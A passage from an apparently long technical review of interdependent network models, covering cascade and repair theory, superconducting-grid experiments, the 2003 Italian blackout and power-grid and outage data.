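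1 − a_A = (1 − p*_A)(1 − r_d·a_B)(1 − r·F(a_A)),

1 − a_B = (1 − p*_B)(1 − r_d·a_A)(1 − r·F(a_B)).

(Majdandzic and colleagues write the same equations multiplied out and allow r to differ between the networks.) Each factor is the probability that a node avoids one kind of failure. Only the middle factor connects the networks, and it affects A just as additional internal faults would. For example, if 68% of B is down and r_d is 0.15, A loses as much as if another 10% of its otherwise sound nodes had developed a fault.

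In the main example, k = 16, m = 8, r = 0.6, r_d = 0.15 and p* = 16% in both networks. The equations then have nine solutions. Each network by itself can be in a high state, a low state or an unstable state between them, which makes three times three combinations. The five that include an unstable state do not last. The other four are stable:

| State | Share of A working | Share of B working |
|---|---|---|
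| Both high | 81% | 81% |
| A high, B low | 75% | 36% |
| A low, B high | 36% | 75% |
| Both low | 32% | 32% |

Other fault levels allow fewer of these states, but always at least one. A system of n networks can have up to 2^n. The simulations by Majdandzic and colleagues, with 20,000 nodes in each network, agree well with the equations. They agree better when nodes have more neighbours, because chance differences between neighbourhoods then matter less.

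Coupling also widens the hysteresis loop. If both networks have the same share of internally failed nodes, they collapse together when that share rises to 24.1% and restart together when it falls to 9.4%, compared with 28.2% and 17.5% for a single network. Coupling lowers the restart threshold more than the collapse threshold because a collapsed partner network has many more failed nodes than a working one.

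#### Why the dependency has to be soft

The value of r_d is low because, if it were 1, a failed node would always take its partner down, and neither network could keep any nodes working if both had internal faults. By the first equation, the working share of A could be at most 1 − p*_A times that of B. By the second, the working share of B could be at most 1 − p*_B times that of A. With internal faults in both networks, both conditions hold only when both shares are zero. A repaired node would fail again because its partner was still down, and the partner would stay down for the same reason.

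In the example with p* = 16%, a state with both networks high exists only while r_d is below about 0.43. Majdandzic and colleagues argue that a model whose only stable state is total collapse cannot describe real systems, so they keep r_d well below 1. The basic model of interdependent networks, by contrast, has strict dependency links and still has a working state, because it removes each failed node permanently and the system can settle with what remains. In Majdandzic and colleagues' model, new faults never stop, and with strict dependency each one would leave a pair of nodes locked in failure.

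#### Ten transitions out of twelve

Four states allow twelve transitions, and ten of these can occur directly. The other two are the exchanges in which one network fails at the moment the other recovers. Suppose A is high and B is low. More faults in A may bring it down, but they also harm B, so both end up low. Repairs in B may bring it up, but they also help A, so both end up high. To get from "A high, B low" to "A low, B high", the system must pass through a state in which both networks are high or both are low.

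Majdandzic and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a government's default, for 17 European and 8 Latin American countries between 2005 and 2014. They counted a country as active when its price had risen over the previous 252 business days. In each region, either most or few of the countries were active for most of the period, and the two regions sometimes switched together and sometimes separately. The model produces the same pattern, but a worldwide crisis could produce it too, by raising the price for most countries at once without anything spreading from one country to another. The model's fit to the data is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism.

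### Dividing repairs between two failed networks

Suppose both networks are low and repair is expensive. Majdandzic and colleagues ask how few repairs will bring both back up. They assume that crews can mend only internal faults, since the other failures clear by themselves once a node's surroundings improve, and that they work fast enough for few new faults to appear in the meantime. In networks of N nodes each, the number of repairs is then

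N(|Δp*_A| + |Δp*_B|),

where Δ stands for the change that the repairs make.

On a map with p*_A along one axis and p*_B along the other, this is the taxicab distance, the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. The plan that needs the least repair is the shortest such route from the system's present position to the region where both networks return to the high state. If both networks are badly damaged, this route ends at a triple point, a corner of the region's boundary where one kind of transition gives way to another. In the example, A restarts at one boundary line while B is still down, B restarts at another once A is up, and the corner is where the two lines meet.

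The equations give the positions of the corners. In this example, the networks are the same as before, but 30% of the nodes in each now have internal faults, and both networks are in the low state.

| Plan | Faults left in A | Faults left in B | Repairs, as a share of N | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort | 9.4% | 9.4% | 41% | both restart |
| More effort in A (triple point) | 8.3% | 15.4% | 36% | both restart |
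| All effort in A | 0% | 30% | 30% | B stays down |

With 20,000 nodes in each network, repairing towards the triple point saves about 970 of 8,200 repairs. Slightly more repair in A lets it restart without help from B. Once A is running, B has more support and can restart with 15.4% of its nodes still faulty. If repairs are split equally, each network has to restart while the other is still down. The networks are alike in this example, so favouring B would take the same number of repairs.

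The order of the repairs doesn't affect the total. Crews could first reduce the share of B's nodes with internal faults to 15.4%, see nothing happen, and then trigger both restarts by finishing the repairs to A, so an operator who judged the plan by its early results might abandon it. If fewer than 8.3% of A's nodes have internal faults at the start, all repairs should go to B.

The saving depends on knowing where the corner is. Crews who stopped slightly short of it would have done nearly all the work and still have both networks down. To find it, they would need to know both networks' thresholds and failure probabilities, which are hard to measure while the networks are failing.

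### Repairing the border of a cascade

*Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2015) again uses the basic model, in which p is the share of A's nodes that survive the initial damage. After each pass of the cascade from A to B, crews try to repair failed nodes along the border.

A failed node is on the border if it has a link to the giant component of its own network. Crews repair a failed pair only if both partners are on the border, and each such pair recovers with probability γ. Repair is limited to the border because equipment is easier to bring to places next to the part that still works. For instance, the working part of a transport system can carry equipment to repair the rest. Also, a node repaired anywhere else would have no connection to the giant component and would fail again in the next step.

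Repair continues as long as a giant component exists and some failed pairs lie on its border, so the process can end only when everything has recovered or nothing is left. For each p, there is a critical repair probability γ_c above which repair overtakes the cascade and restores the system to its original state. Below γ_c, the system collapses despite the repairs.

For two networks in which every node has five links, the equations of the basic model give a collapse at p = 0.474 without repair. With γ = 0.5, Di Muro and colleagues find that the system still collapses at p = 0.391 but recovers completely at p = 0.392. This gives three phases:

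- Above p = 0.474, the system survives without help, and repair only restores what it has lost.
- Between 0.392 and 0.474, it survives because of the repairs.
- At 0.391 and below, repairs with γ = 0.5 come too slowly to save it.

In this case, with border repair the system can absorb the initial loss of 61% of A's nodes, up from 53%. This gain is limited considering how much repair the model allows. At p = 0.4, the model's formulas put 34% of A and 22% of B in the giant components after the first pass. About a third of all pairs are then on the shared border, because in a random graph almost every node is close to the giant component. With γ = 0.5, crews restore half of these pairs, or 17% of the whole system, before the next stage of the cascade.

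Just above the threshold, repairs and failures are almost balanced, and the process takes many steps. Full recovery is slow even after mild damage, since it takes a long time to reach the last few failed nodes. Simulations with a million nodes confirm the theory, with thresholds at most 8% lower than predicted. The simulated networks do slightly better because neighbouring nodes that recover together also regain the links between them. Very near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance, as it does without repair.

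Border repair can save a system during the cascade, but the same crews with the same γ can achieve nothing once the giant component is gone, because there is no border left to work from. To restart the system, they would first have to build a new working core.

#### Networks with one-way links

Electricity usually flows one way, from generators to customers. Perez and La Rocca (2024), in *Recovery of contour nodes in interdependent directed networks*, therefore give every connectivity link a direction. The working part of each network is now its giant strongly connected component, in which directed paths lead from every node to every other. A failed node is on the border only if it has at least one link from this component and at least one into it, so fewer nodes qualify. Only a share q of the nodes in each network depends on a partner, and crews can also repair border nodes that have no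 such partner.

At both q = 0.5 and q = 1, the networks again either recover completely or collapse completely, with the same three phases. Repair prevents collapse over a wider range of damage at q = 1. Weakly coupled networks survive more damage without repair, and by the time they need it, fewer border nodes are left to repair.

Perez and La Rocca also tested the method on a map of internet routers, reduced to 37,777 nodes. They used the same map for both networks and assigned link directions and dependencies at random, so only the pattern of links within each network comes from data. At γ = 0.5, they compared border repair with a strategy that tries to repair failed nodes everywhere. When both strategies succeeded, border repair needed fewer repairs, because the other strategy kept repairing nodes that failed again in the next step. After heavier damage, only repair everywhere succeeded,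 and for q = 0.5 it took more than 1.5 times as many repairs as there are nodes in the whole system.

### What the models assume about repair crews

Valdez and colleagues present the triple-point method and border repair side by side as strategies for interdependent networks. The two rest on very different assumptions:

| | Majdandzic and colleagues | Di Muro and colleagues | Perez and La Rocca |
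|---|---|---|---|
| What crews can repair | internal faults, anywhere | failed pairs on both borders | failed nodes on the border, with or without a partner |
| Limit on repairs | total number, which the plan minimises | success rate γ, no limit on number | success rate γ, no limit on number |
| Speed | faster than new faults appear | one round per cascade stage, from the first stage | one round per cascade stage, from the first stage |
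| What crews must know | fault levels and failure parameters of both networks | both giant components and all partners | the same, and the direction of links |

Majdandzic and colleagues and Di Muro and colleagues give different repair advice because their models set different conditions for a node to work. In the Majdandzic model, a node needs enough working neighbours, and because links and faults are random, only the number of repairs in each network matters. In the Di Muro model, a node must be connected to the giant component, so whether a repair lasts depends on its location. Nodes in a real grid probably need both. None of the plans here covers both a limited number of crews and a choice of where to send them, although a grid operator faces both after a storm.

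The most generous assumption in border repair is that the number of crews is unlimited. Perez and La Rocca describe γ as the success rate in the best case, with resources always available. A fixed number of crews would repair a smaller share of a long border, which is when repair is most needed. Geography would also change the result, because the border around one large hole is a thin line and crews could restore only a small part of the damage in each round. *The healing strategy by prioritizing minimum degree against localized attacks* (2018) cautions that a recovery strategy suited to random failures may not suit damage concentrated in one place.

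All three models also keep the crews' abilities constant while the networks fail. *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks* instead makes the repair rate at each place depend on the state of a supporting network nearby, such as the roads that crews use to reach a damaged power line or the communication network that directs them. The rate falls roughly in proportion to the share of the supporting network that is down. Two networks that can operate normally without each other may therefore still be interdependent, because each depends on the other for repair. A constant γ would overstate the chance of recovery in such a system, especially after severe damage.

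## Laboratory tests with coupled superconductors

Testing these models on real infrastructure would mean repeatedly damaging a national power grid step by step until it failed, then repairing it the same way. Gross and colleagues note that the theory had not been proven in real systems because nobody can control infrastructure to that degree. Physicists at Bar-Ilan University in Israel therefore built a small system that lets them control the damage, the recovery and the coupling between two networks.

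### Two grids joined by heat

A superconductor loses its electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The resistance returns if the current exceeds a critical value, which falls as the material warms. In *Interdependent superconducting networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2023) used amorphous indium oxide, a disordered material whose critical temperature and critical current vary from place to place. It becomes superconducting at about 3 kelvin (K), three degrees above absolute zero.

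They shaped a film 50 nanometres thick into a grid of 31 by 31 strips, each 4 micrometres wide and 720 micrometres long. The crossings divide the strips into 1,860 segments. They covered this grid with 100 to 150 nanometres of aluminium oxide and laid a second grid of the same shape on top. The oxide blocks electric current but lets heat through.

A superconducting segment gives off no heat. Once it turns normal, it has resistance again and the current heats it. The heat reaches the other grid and can push segments there above their critical temperature. Current in that grid then shifts to other segments, some of which may exceed their critical current and turn normal too. Their heat then reaches the first grid.

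| In the network models | In the superconductors |
|---|---|
| A part works | A segment is superconducting |
| Connectivity | Electric current within one grid |
| Dependency | Heat passing between segments |
| Damage and repair | Warming and cooling |
| Coupling strength (q) | Size of the current |

The current sets the coupling strength because the heat grows with its square. Bonamassa and colleagues compare raising the current to increasing the share of nodes that depend on a partner. They measure each grid's total resistance, which stays near zero as long as a superconducting path crosses the grid.

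### Gradual apart, abrupt together

When only one grid carried current, it lost its superconductivity gradually as it warmed and regained it along the same curve as it cooled, with each grid changing at its own temperature. When both carried currents of about 15 microamperes (µA) or more, they switched together and abruptly, and recovered only after cooling below the temperature at which they had failed. The more disordered grid, which has the lower critical temperature, led the failure, and the other grid led the recovery.

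Bonamassa and colleagues plot the measured hysteresis loop but do not state its width. In their simulation of the samples at 24 µA, superconductivity disappears at 2.08 K on warming and returns at 1.88 K on cooling, a loop 0.20 K wide. The preprint *Interdependent Superconducting Networks* (Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports a measured recovery temperature of about 1.8 K.

A master's thesis on these experiments, Laav (2021), *Abrupt Phase-Transitions in Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, qualifies the contrast between single and coupled grids. In Laav's measurements, single grids also had abrupt, hysteretic transitions from about 25 µA, compared with 20 µA for the coupled pair. The published comparison at 24 µA therefore lies in a narrow range where only the pair jumps. At equal power, the hysteresis loop was wider for coupled grids, measured as the gap between the temperatures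 at which the resistance passes half its maximum on warming and on cooling.

This leaves open whether the second grid matters as a network or mainly as an extra source of heat. If both grids have the same resistance, a pair carrying 20 µA each gives off 28% more heat than a single grid carrying 25 µA.

### Why the failed state persists

Bonamassa and colleagues also derive a simplified theory in which all segments of one grid warm all segments of the other equally. For grid A it gives

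R_A = r_A · exp(−b_A/√(T + γI²R_B − T_A)).

Here R_A and R_B are the resistances of the two grids, T is the temperature of the surroundings and I is the current. The term γI²R_B is how much B warms A, and T_A is the temperature above which A alone has resistance at that current. The constants r_A and b_A describe the material. If the expression under the root is zero or negative, R_A is zero. The equation for B has the same form.

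With their parameters and a current of 24, the thresholds T_A and T_B are 2.06 and 2.51, in model units that roughly follow kelvin and microamperes. Suppose the surroundings are at 2.0. If both grids are superconducting, neither produces heat, so both stay below their thresholds. If both are normal, A warms B to 3.4 and B warms A to 2.8, which keeps both above their thresholds and therefore normal. Solving the equations at other temperatures gives a hysteresis loop from 1.82 to 2.11.

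The superconductors show hysteresis because failed segments keep one another failed by giving off heat, whereas in the viability model a failed node cannot restart because it lacks working neighbours. The theory also predicts that above a current of about 40, a pair that has become normal stays normal even at absolute zero, unless the current is reduced. The 2023 measurements, at currents up to about 25 µA, did not reach this regime.

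The detailed simulation has a weaker physical basis, because it lets each segment heat only the one directly above or below it. With the conductance that Bonamassa and colleagues calculate for the oxide, an evenly distributed current of 24 µA would warm the partner segment by less than a millionth of a kelvin. They multiply this warming by about 1.7 million, the ratio between the time heat needs to cross the oxide and the time the current needs to settle. But in a steady state, a segment gives off heat as fast as it produces it, so it is hard to see why that ratio should matter. The segments are more plausibly coupled by heat that builds up across the whole sample. Bonamassa and colleagues report that a global coupling gives qualitatively similar results, so the jump and the loop don't depend on the local coupling.

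### Large samples jump and small ones do not

In a later study, *The random cascading origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Gross and colleagues varied the size of the samples, up to 416 by 416 segments per grid. They kept the temperature fixed and changed the current instead. The grids lost superconductivity at a critical value as the current rose and regained it at a lower value as the current fell.

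Small samples switched smoothly, and their two critical currents were the same. Gross and colleagues attribute this to small samples producing too little heat to couple the grids strongly. In the percolation models, a finite size only blurs the threshold, but in the experiment it also changes the coupling. A small test system could therefore decline gradually even though a larger one built the same way would collapse.

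Before the large samples recovered, their resistance R already fell along an increasingly steep curve:

R − R_c is proportional to (I − I_c)^(1/2),

where I_c is the critical current for recovery and R_c is the resistance just before the jump. This is the square-root approach of a mixed-order transition.

### A plateau lasting thousands of seconds

To see how the switch unfolds over time, Gross and colleagues started with a sample in the normal state and abruptly lowered the current to just below I_c. The resistance remained almost constant for up to thousands of seconds, then dropped to zero. The duration of this plateau was proportional to 1/√(I_c − I), so it was shorter at lower currents. It also grew as N^(1/3), where N is the number of segments in a grid. Both scaling laws match those of cascades in the basic percolation model.

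They interpret the plateau as a chain in which each segment that switches causes, on average, one segment in the other grid to switch. They measure this average, called the branching factor, by dividing the change in resistance during one time interval by the change during the previous interval. The ratio was below 1 when the current stayed above I_c, above 1 when it was below I_c, and equal to 1 at the threshold. In the published abstract, they recommend the branching factor as an early warning of collapse.

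The ratio is indirect evidence for such a chain, because any steady drift in resistance gives a value of 1, whether or not each segment triggers exactly one other. The absolute duration also needs explaining. Gross and colleagues estimate that heat passes between the grids in a millionth of a second or less. At that pace, all 346,000 segments in the largest pair could switch one after another in under half a second. The steps must therefore be much slower, or segments must switch back and forth many times.

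These measurements also concern recovery rather than collapse, since the sample went from normal to superconducting. Gross and colleagues expect collapse to be analogous. But in the earlier simulations by Bonamassa and colleagues, the plateau before a collapse followed an exponent of about 0.65 instead of 0.5, which they attribute to obstacles that slow the growth of normal regions.

The square-root laws arise whenever a stable state merges with an unstable one, as the two crossings do in the diagram for the basic model, so they are not specific to networks. Together, these laws and the plateau's growth with sample size support the idea that feedback acts across the whole sample, but they don't identify its path.

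### One grid is enough

In *From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025), Sallem, Yadid and colleagues tested a single grid of indium oxide instead of a pair. At a sufficiently high current, it showed the same abrupt switch, hysteresis loop, square-root approach and long plateau. The single grid needed more current than a pair because it had fewer segments to produce heat. The result resembles Bashan and Havlin's model, in which connectivity links and dependency links join nodes of the same network.

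To test whether heat was responsible, the researchers built single grids on glass and on silicon, which conducts heat about 50,000 times better than glass at 2 K. At 1 µA, both grids changed gradually. At 100 µA, the grid on glass switched abruptly and showed hysteresis, while the one on silicon still changed gradually. At 170 µA, the grid on silicon also switched abruptly and showed hysteresis. A material that conducts heat poorly under the grid strengthens the coupling because it keeps heat in the sample.

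At the same current, the grids on glass and silicon failed at similar temperatures, but the one on glass had to become colder before it recovered. This fits the explanation based on heat, because a superconducting grid produces no heat until it starts to fail, while a normal grid has to cool despite its own heating.

Sallem and colleagues also mapped the current in a niobium grid with a scanning magnetic sensor. At 0.1 milliamperes, the current followed complicated paths during the gradual transition. At 1 milliampere, the transition was abrupt, and the maps showed only the patterns of the fully superconducting and fully normal states.

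The experiment with different materials is the strongest evidence that heat causes the jump, because it changes how heat escapes while keeping the grid's design the same. It also weakens the claim that the jump requires two networks. Physicists already knew that a superconductor heated by its own current can have two stable states, as Gurevich and Mints reviewed in 1987. Network theory also explains how the switch spreads through a disordered grid and how long it takes.

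### When heat travels only part of the way

In the lattice models, an intermediate distance between partners was the most dangerous. *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test whether the same is true when heat couples the networks. The model is calibrated to the earlier experiments, and the range r is the typical distance heat spreads while the grid responds.

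During cooling, a single grid of 100 by 100 segments changed gradually when r was very small. At intermediate r, superconducting regions formed and spread until they filled the grid. When heat reached the whole grid, scattered segments switched during a long plateau before a mixed-order jump. Superconductivity returned at the highest temperature when r was intermediate, for example at 1.74 K for r = 1.7 segments, compared with 1.70 K for r = 100.

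A segment that becomes superconducting stops heating its surroundings, which helps other segments recover. Thermal coupling can therefore spread recovery as well as failure, unlike the dependency links in the basic model. The current also affects the direction in which recovery spreads. In the simulations, superconducting regions first spread across the grid at right angles to the current, then along it, one column after another, so the resistance falls at a steady rate.

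In simulations by Yadid and colleagues, two coupled grids stayed superconducting to a slightly higher temperature when heat spread across the whole sample than when it stayed where it arose. This contradicts the lattice models, which give dependency links the same strength at every distance, whereas heat that spreads further is weaker at each place. Concentrated heat also does more harm because it reaches segments that are already carrying extra current from a failed neighbour. Yadid and colleagues present the result as proof that spreading heat can stabilise the grids in one particular set-up, and do not claim that this holds generally.

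These are predictions for future experiments. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin noted in 2023 that the intermediate range had not yet been explored in the laboratory. Li, Gallos and Havlin (2026) also describe experiments on single grids with a controlled heat range as upcoming.

### What carries over to infrastructure

The experiments show that two interactions that reinforce each other can produce the predicted jump and hysteresis loop in a real material. A single laboratory ran them, in collaboration with theorists who had developed the network models, so replication elsewhere would strengthen the result.

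The superconductor experiments do not show that power grids or computer systems have the necessary couplings. The same pair of superconducting grids changes gradually at 10 µA and jumps at 24 µA, so knowing that two systems affect each other isn't enough to predict an abrupt collapse. For infrastructure, one would need to measure the branching factor between the two systems and see whether it approaches one as damage accumulates. Sallem and colleagues suggest that traffic jams, information overload and brain activity may involve similar pairs of interactions, but they measured only superconductors.

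Heat is also a more dependable coupling than most links between infrastructures. Every normal segment gives off heat while current flows, and no segment has protection against it comparable to a computer's backup battery.

Recovery is even harder to compare. The superconducting grids recover when they are cold enough or carry little enough current, without source nodes or repair crews. A power station that has shut down may need electricity from elsewhere to restart, and it does not heat its neighbours. The experiments support the idea that a failed state can sustain itself, but they do not test the viability model's prediction of how many source nodes a restart requires.

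## Do real power and communication networks behave this way?

The blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003 is the field's standard example of a collapse in interdependent networks. In *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, Michael Danziger and Albert-László Barabási note that researchers, including Buldyrev and colleagues, often use it to illustrate how electricity and communications can bring each other down. The official investigation, however, describes a different sequence of events.

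### What failed first in Italy

The first line to fail was in Switzerland, according to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe. The line, from Mettlen to Lavorgo, was loaded to about 86% of its capacity. It had warmed and sagged, and at 03:01 current jumped from it to a tree. Protection equipment disconnected the line, and its load shifted to nearby lines. One of them, from Sils to Soazza, now carried about 110% of its nominal capacity, which it could sustain for roughly 15 minutes.

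The Swiss operators did not know about this time limit. Ten minutes after the first failure, they phoned the control centre in Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts (MW) less. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but the reduction was too small. At 03:25 the second line also sagged too close to a tree and disconnected. The remaining lines into Italy overloaded and disconnected within about 12 seconds.

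Italy had lost imports of about 6,600 MW, a quarter of what it was using. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (Hz). Automatic equipment disconnected about 10,900 MW of demand, more than the lost imports, but power stations producing about 7,500 MW also shut down. After two and a half minutes the frequency had fallen to 47.5 Hz, the level at which the remaining generators disconnect to avoid damage. Mainland Italy and Sicily lost power, except for one area in the south that a single power station kept supplied.

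The collapse was abrupt, but none of the four main reasons UCTE gives for it is a failure of the communication network. UCTE also lists why 62 thermal generating units shut down, and loss of communications is not among the causes. Half of the units shut down because of low frequency, and the others for reasons such as turbine faults or low voltage.

Better communication might even have prevented the blackout. UCTE says the right response to the first failure was to stop the pumps that were refilling reservoirs at storage plants near the Swiss border. Pumping in Italy was using about 3,500 MW at the time, more than ten times the reduction the Swiss operators requested.

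### Communications and the Italian restart

The communication network did fail, but only three hours after the collapse. At 06:31 the national control centre in Rome lost all data from the Florence area and the north of Rome because a telecommunications network was down. At 08:50 it also lost data from Naples and Palermo. UCTE judged that the first loss had little effect on restoration time, but that the second made it harder to coordinate the work in central and southern Italy. Restoration went more slowly than planned between 08:00 and noon, mainly because of faulty remote controls, and staff had to travel to important substations to operate the switches.

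So in Italy, communication failures prolonged the blackout but did not spread it. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) draw the same distinction in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, as do Danziger and Barabási.

The three-hour delay would fit telecommunications equipment running on batteries until they were empty, although UCTE's account of the restoration gives no cause. The control centre regained its data from Florence and northern Rome at 13:17, the same minute that crews finished restoring supply in Rome. This suggests that telecommunications needed grid power to recover, while parts of the grid needed telecommunications to recover quickly. Such a mutual dependency acts over hours, and batteries remove it if power returns before they run out.

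### Power flow instead of contagion

Engineers had criticised topological models, which represent only the pattern of links, before the Italian example became popular among physicists. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) subjected power networks to random failures and targeted attacks, and compared two topological measures, the typical path length between nodes and the loss of connectivity, with the size of the resulting blackout. They concluded that topological measures alone can be misleading.

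Real power grids differ from these models mainly because their failures do not spread from neighbour to neighbour. When a line disconnects, its current redistributes over every parallel path, and the line that overloads next may be far away. In the 1996 blackout in the western United States, many successive failures were hundreds of miles apart (Korkali et al.).

They tested how much this matters by simulating failures in two ways, on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links and on four artificial networks of the same size. In their contagion model, a node fails when the share of its neighbours that have failed exceeds a threshold chosen at random for that node. In their power-flow model, the computer recalculates the current in every line after each failure and disconnects the most overloaded line.

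The two models ranked the networks almost identically. Networks with hubs withstood random failures best, while lattices and the Polish grid did worst. But the Polish grid was much more vulnerable in the power-flow model than in the contagion model, and its chance of survival declined more gradually as the initial damage grew. Korkali and colleagues caution that this gradual decline may be an average over many abrupt collapses, each at a different level of damage. The decline is therefore not evidence that a single blackout would develop gradually.

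#### When more coupling lowers the risk

For the second comparison, Korkali and colleagues added a communication network. They copied the Polish grid, rewired 10% of the copy's links at random, and connected a share q of the grid's nodes to the communication nodes at the same places. A control centre sits at the most central communication node. Once per simulated minute, it collects measurements from all the nodes it can reach and calculates which reductions in supply and demand would best relieve the overloaded lines. It minimises

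demand cut + 100 × remaining overload,

so it accepts a large cut in demand to remove a small overload.

Korkali and colleagues compared the percolation model of Buldyrev and colleagues with three versions of this system:

| Model | If a place loses power | If its communication node fails | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation | communication node fails | grid node fails | less robust |
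| Vulnerable | communication node fails | generators and demand there disconnect | less robust |
| Intermediate | communication node may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | control centre can no longer monitor or control the place | more robust |
| Ideal | communication node keeps working | does not occur | more robust |

They removed 5% of the nodes at random, repeated each simulation 1,000 times, and counted how often at least half of the original demand still had power. For the percolation model, they counted how often at least half of the nodes remained in the giant component. The effect of coupling was consistent from no coupling (q = 0) to full coupling (q = 1). Full coupling was best in the intermediate and ideal versions, and no coupling was best in the vulnerable version and the percolation model. How much coupling harms the vulnerable version depends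 on the measure. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, an earlier version of the work, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) found that coupling reduced the average demand served only slightly.

Valdez and colleagues, who work with percolation models, reply that the two sets of results are compatible. Coupling makes the grid more robust if a power station keeps running when its control node fails, and less robust if the station stops too. On this view, the disagreement is about whether control systems and power stations are joined by strict dependency links.

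Engineering practice mostly supports Korkali and colleagues on that point. Grid operators use their own control networks rather than the public internet, and nearly all the nodes in those networks have batteries. A station that loses contact with the control centre keeps operating under local control, and the automatic protection against low frequency needs only local measurements.

However, the simulations favour coupling in other ways. The q = 0 case has no central control, so comparing against it mainly shows the value of having a control system, which real grids already have. The simulated control centre also always finds the best response, whereas the Swiss operators in 2003 didn't know how long their line could carry the overload. Because the damage starts in the grid, the simulations do not test what happens when faulty software or an attacker disrupts the control system first.

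In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) take a position between the two sides. In their model, power nodes need control signals to operate safely and communication nodes need electricity, and these dependencies can cause cascades. But they also consider the power-flow equations essential to the model. Their proposed control policy first identifies which failures are unavoidable because nodes have lost their physical connection, then redirects power so that the remaining communication nodes keep their supply and no line overloads. In many scenarios, the policy came close to the best possible result.

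The Polish grid is also too sparse for the basic percolation model. Its mean degree is 2.42, slightly below the 2.4554 that two unrelated Erdős–Rényi graphs need to have a mutual giant component. Applied literally, the model implies that the grid and an equally sparse control network could not work together even when undamaged. Korkali and colleagues avoid this problem because most of the links in their two networks coincide.

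### Percolation on maps of real networks

Filippo Radicchi tested the effect of coinciding links on real data in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*. His method takes the complete maps of two networks and calculates, for each node separately, the probability of belonging to the mutual giant component. It divides a node's neighbours into those it has in both networks and those it has in only one. For node i, the probability is

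s_i = p[C_i + (1 − C_i)·A_i·B_i],

where p is the surviving fraction. C_i is the probability that at least one neighbour from both networks leads to the mutual giant component. A_i and B_i are the same probability for the neighbours that i has only in A or only in B. The product A_i·B_i produces the jump, as the square does in the basic model. If C_i dominates, a single connection is enough, and the transition is smooth.

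Pairs of human protein networks, in which each network represents a different kind of interaction, declined smoothly. So did pairs from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, in which each network represents a different kind of synapse. Radicchi attributes the smooth decline to the position of the links found in both networks of a pair, which form a well-connected core. The number of shared links does not explain it, since fewer than 10% of the links were shared in five of the six biological pairs.

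Radicchi also paired the domestic routes that Delta, American Airlines and United flew in January 2014. These pairs collapsed abruptly, but with a smaller jump than unrelated random networks would show, because the major airports all belong to the shared core. He concludes that real interdependent networks may be less fragile than researchers had believed.

His calculations use real links but assume the dependencies. In the model, an airport that drops out of Delta's network also drops out of American's, although American's flights don't need Delta's. The results therefore show how the layout of real networks would affect a cascade if failures passed between them, but not whether failures actually pass between them. The data include no power or communication networks. However, control networks tend to follow the grid closely, so the two probably share enough links to soften this kind of collapse.

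### Repair slows down when damage is widespread

Danziger and Barabási say there is limited evidence for strict dependencies between infrastructures, because a communication failure rarely causes an electrical one. They looked for interdependence in repair instead. Their "Outage Observatory", a set of programs, continuously records the live outage maps of electricity companies across the United States. In 2019 it recorded over five million outages, with the place, start and repair time of each.

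For each company, Danziger and Barabási compared the number of outages at a given time with the number of repairs made in the same period. If crews repair a constant share of the outages per hour, the points lie on a straight line. For most companies, the points lay on this line 95% of the time. During large disasters, such as a windstorm in the northern Midwest on 19 July 2019 that caused over 55,000 outages, crews repaired a smaller share of the outages per hour. When all the large events were plotted together, the points fell on a single curve that bent away from the straight line.

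They explain the curve by damage to the networks that repair crews need, such as roads and telephone networks. In their model, the repair rate at a place is

r₀[1 − α(1 − y)],

where r₀ is the normal rate, y is the share of the supporting network that works nearby, and α measures how much repair depends on it. With α = 0 the damage to the other network makes no difference, and with α = 1 repair stops when that network is completely down. Curves calculated with α = 1 had the same shape as the observed one, while those with lower values did not. By itself, this is modest evidence, since a shortage of crews would also slow repairs after a large storm.

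Danziger and Barabási therefore examined Tropical Depression Imelda, which flooded parts of Houston and the surrounding area in September 2019. Within ten hours, crews repaired more than 95% of the outages over 30 kilometres from flooded roads, about as fast as without a storm. But 40% of the outages within 5 kilometres of a flooded road lasted longer than ten hours. A shortage of crews should have slowed repairs throughout a company's area. Near the roads, the number of repairs also fell as damage increased, whereas a shortage of crews would hold it at a maximum.

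The comparison makes a general shortage of crews an unlikely explanation, but it cannot fully isolate the effect of the flooded roads. Floodwater may also have caused more serious electrical damage near those roads, which would take longer to repair even if every road were open. Flooded roads caused severe delays in Beaumont and north-east Houston but only minor ones in central Houston.

Two networks can also depend on each other for repair. After Hurricane Sandy, researchers documented at least 85 cases in which the recovery of one infrastructure depended on another. Flooded roads delayed the repair of power lines, and some of those roads had drainage pumps that needed electricity.

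#### Can slow repair produce hysteresis?

If each network's repair depends on the other, Danziger and Barabási's model can have two stable states. Let R be the normal repair rate divided by the rate at which new damage occurs. For two networks with the same properties, the damaged share f of the nodes satisfies

f = 1/(1 + R[1 − α(1 − w)]),

where w is the probability that a link leads to the largest working cluster. (The 2020 preprint defines this probability the other way round, but then total failure would not be a solution, as the paper says it is.) For Erdős–Rényi graphs with a mean degree of 4, w = (1 − f)(1 − e^(−4w)), and the two equations give these thresholds:

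| Dependence of repair on the other network (α) | Working system fails when R falls below | Failed system recovers when R rises above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | no value is enough |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 0.73 or less | no jump | no jump |

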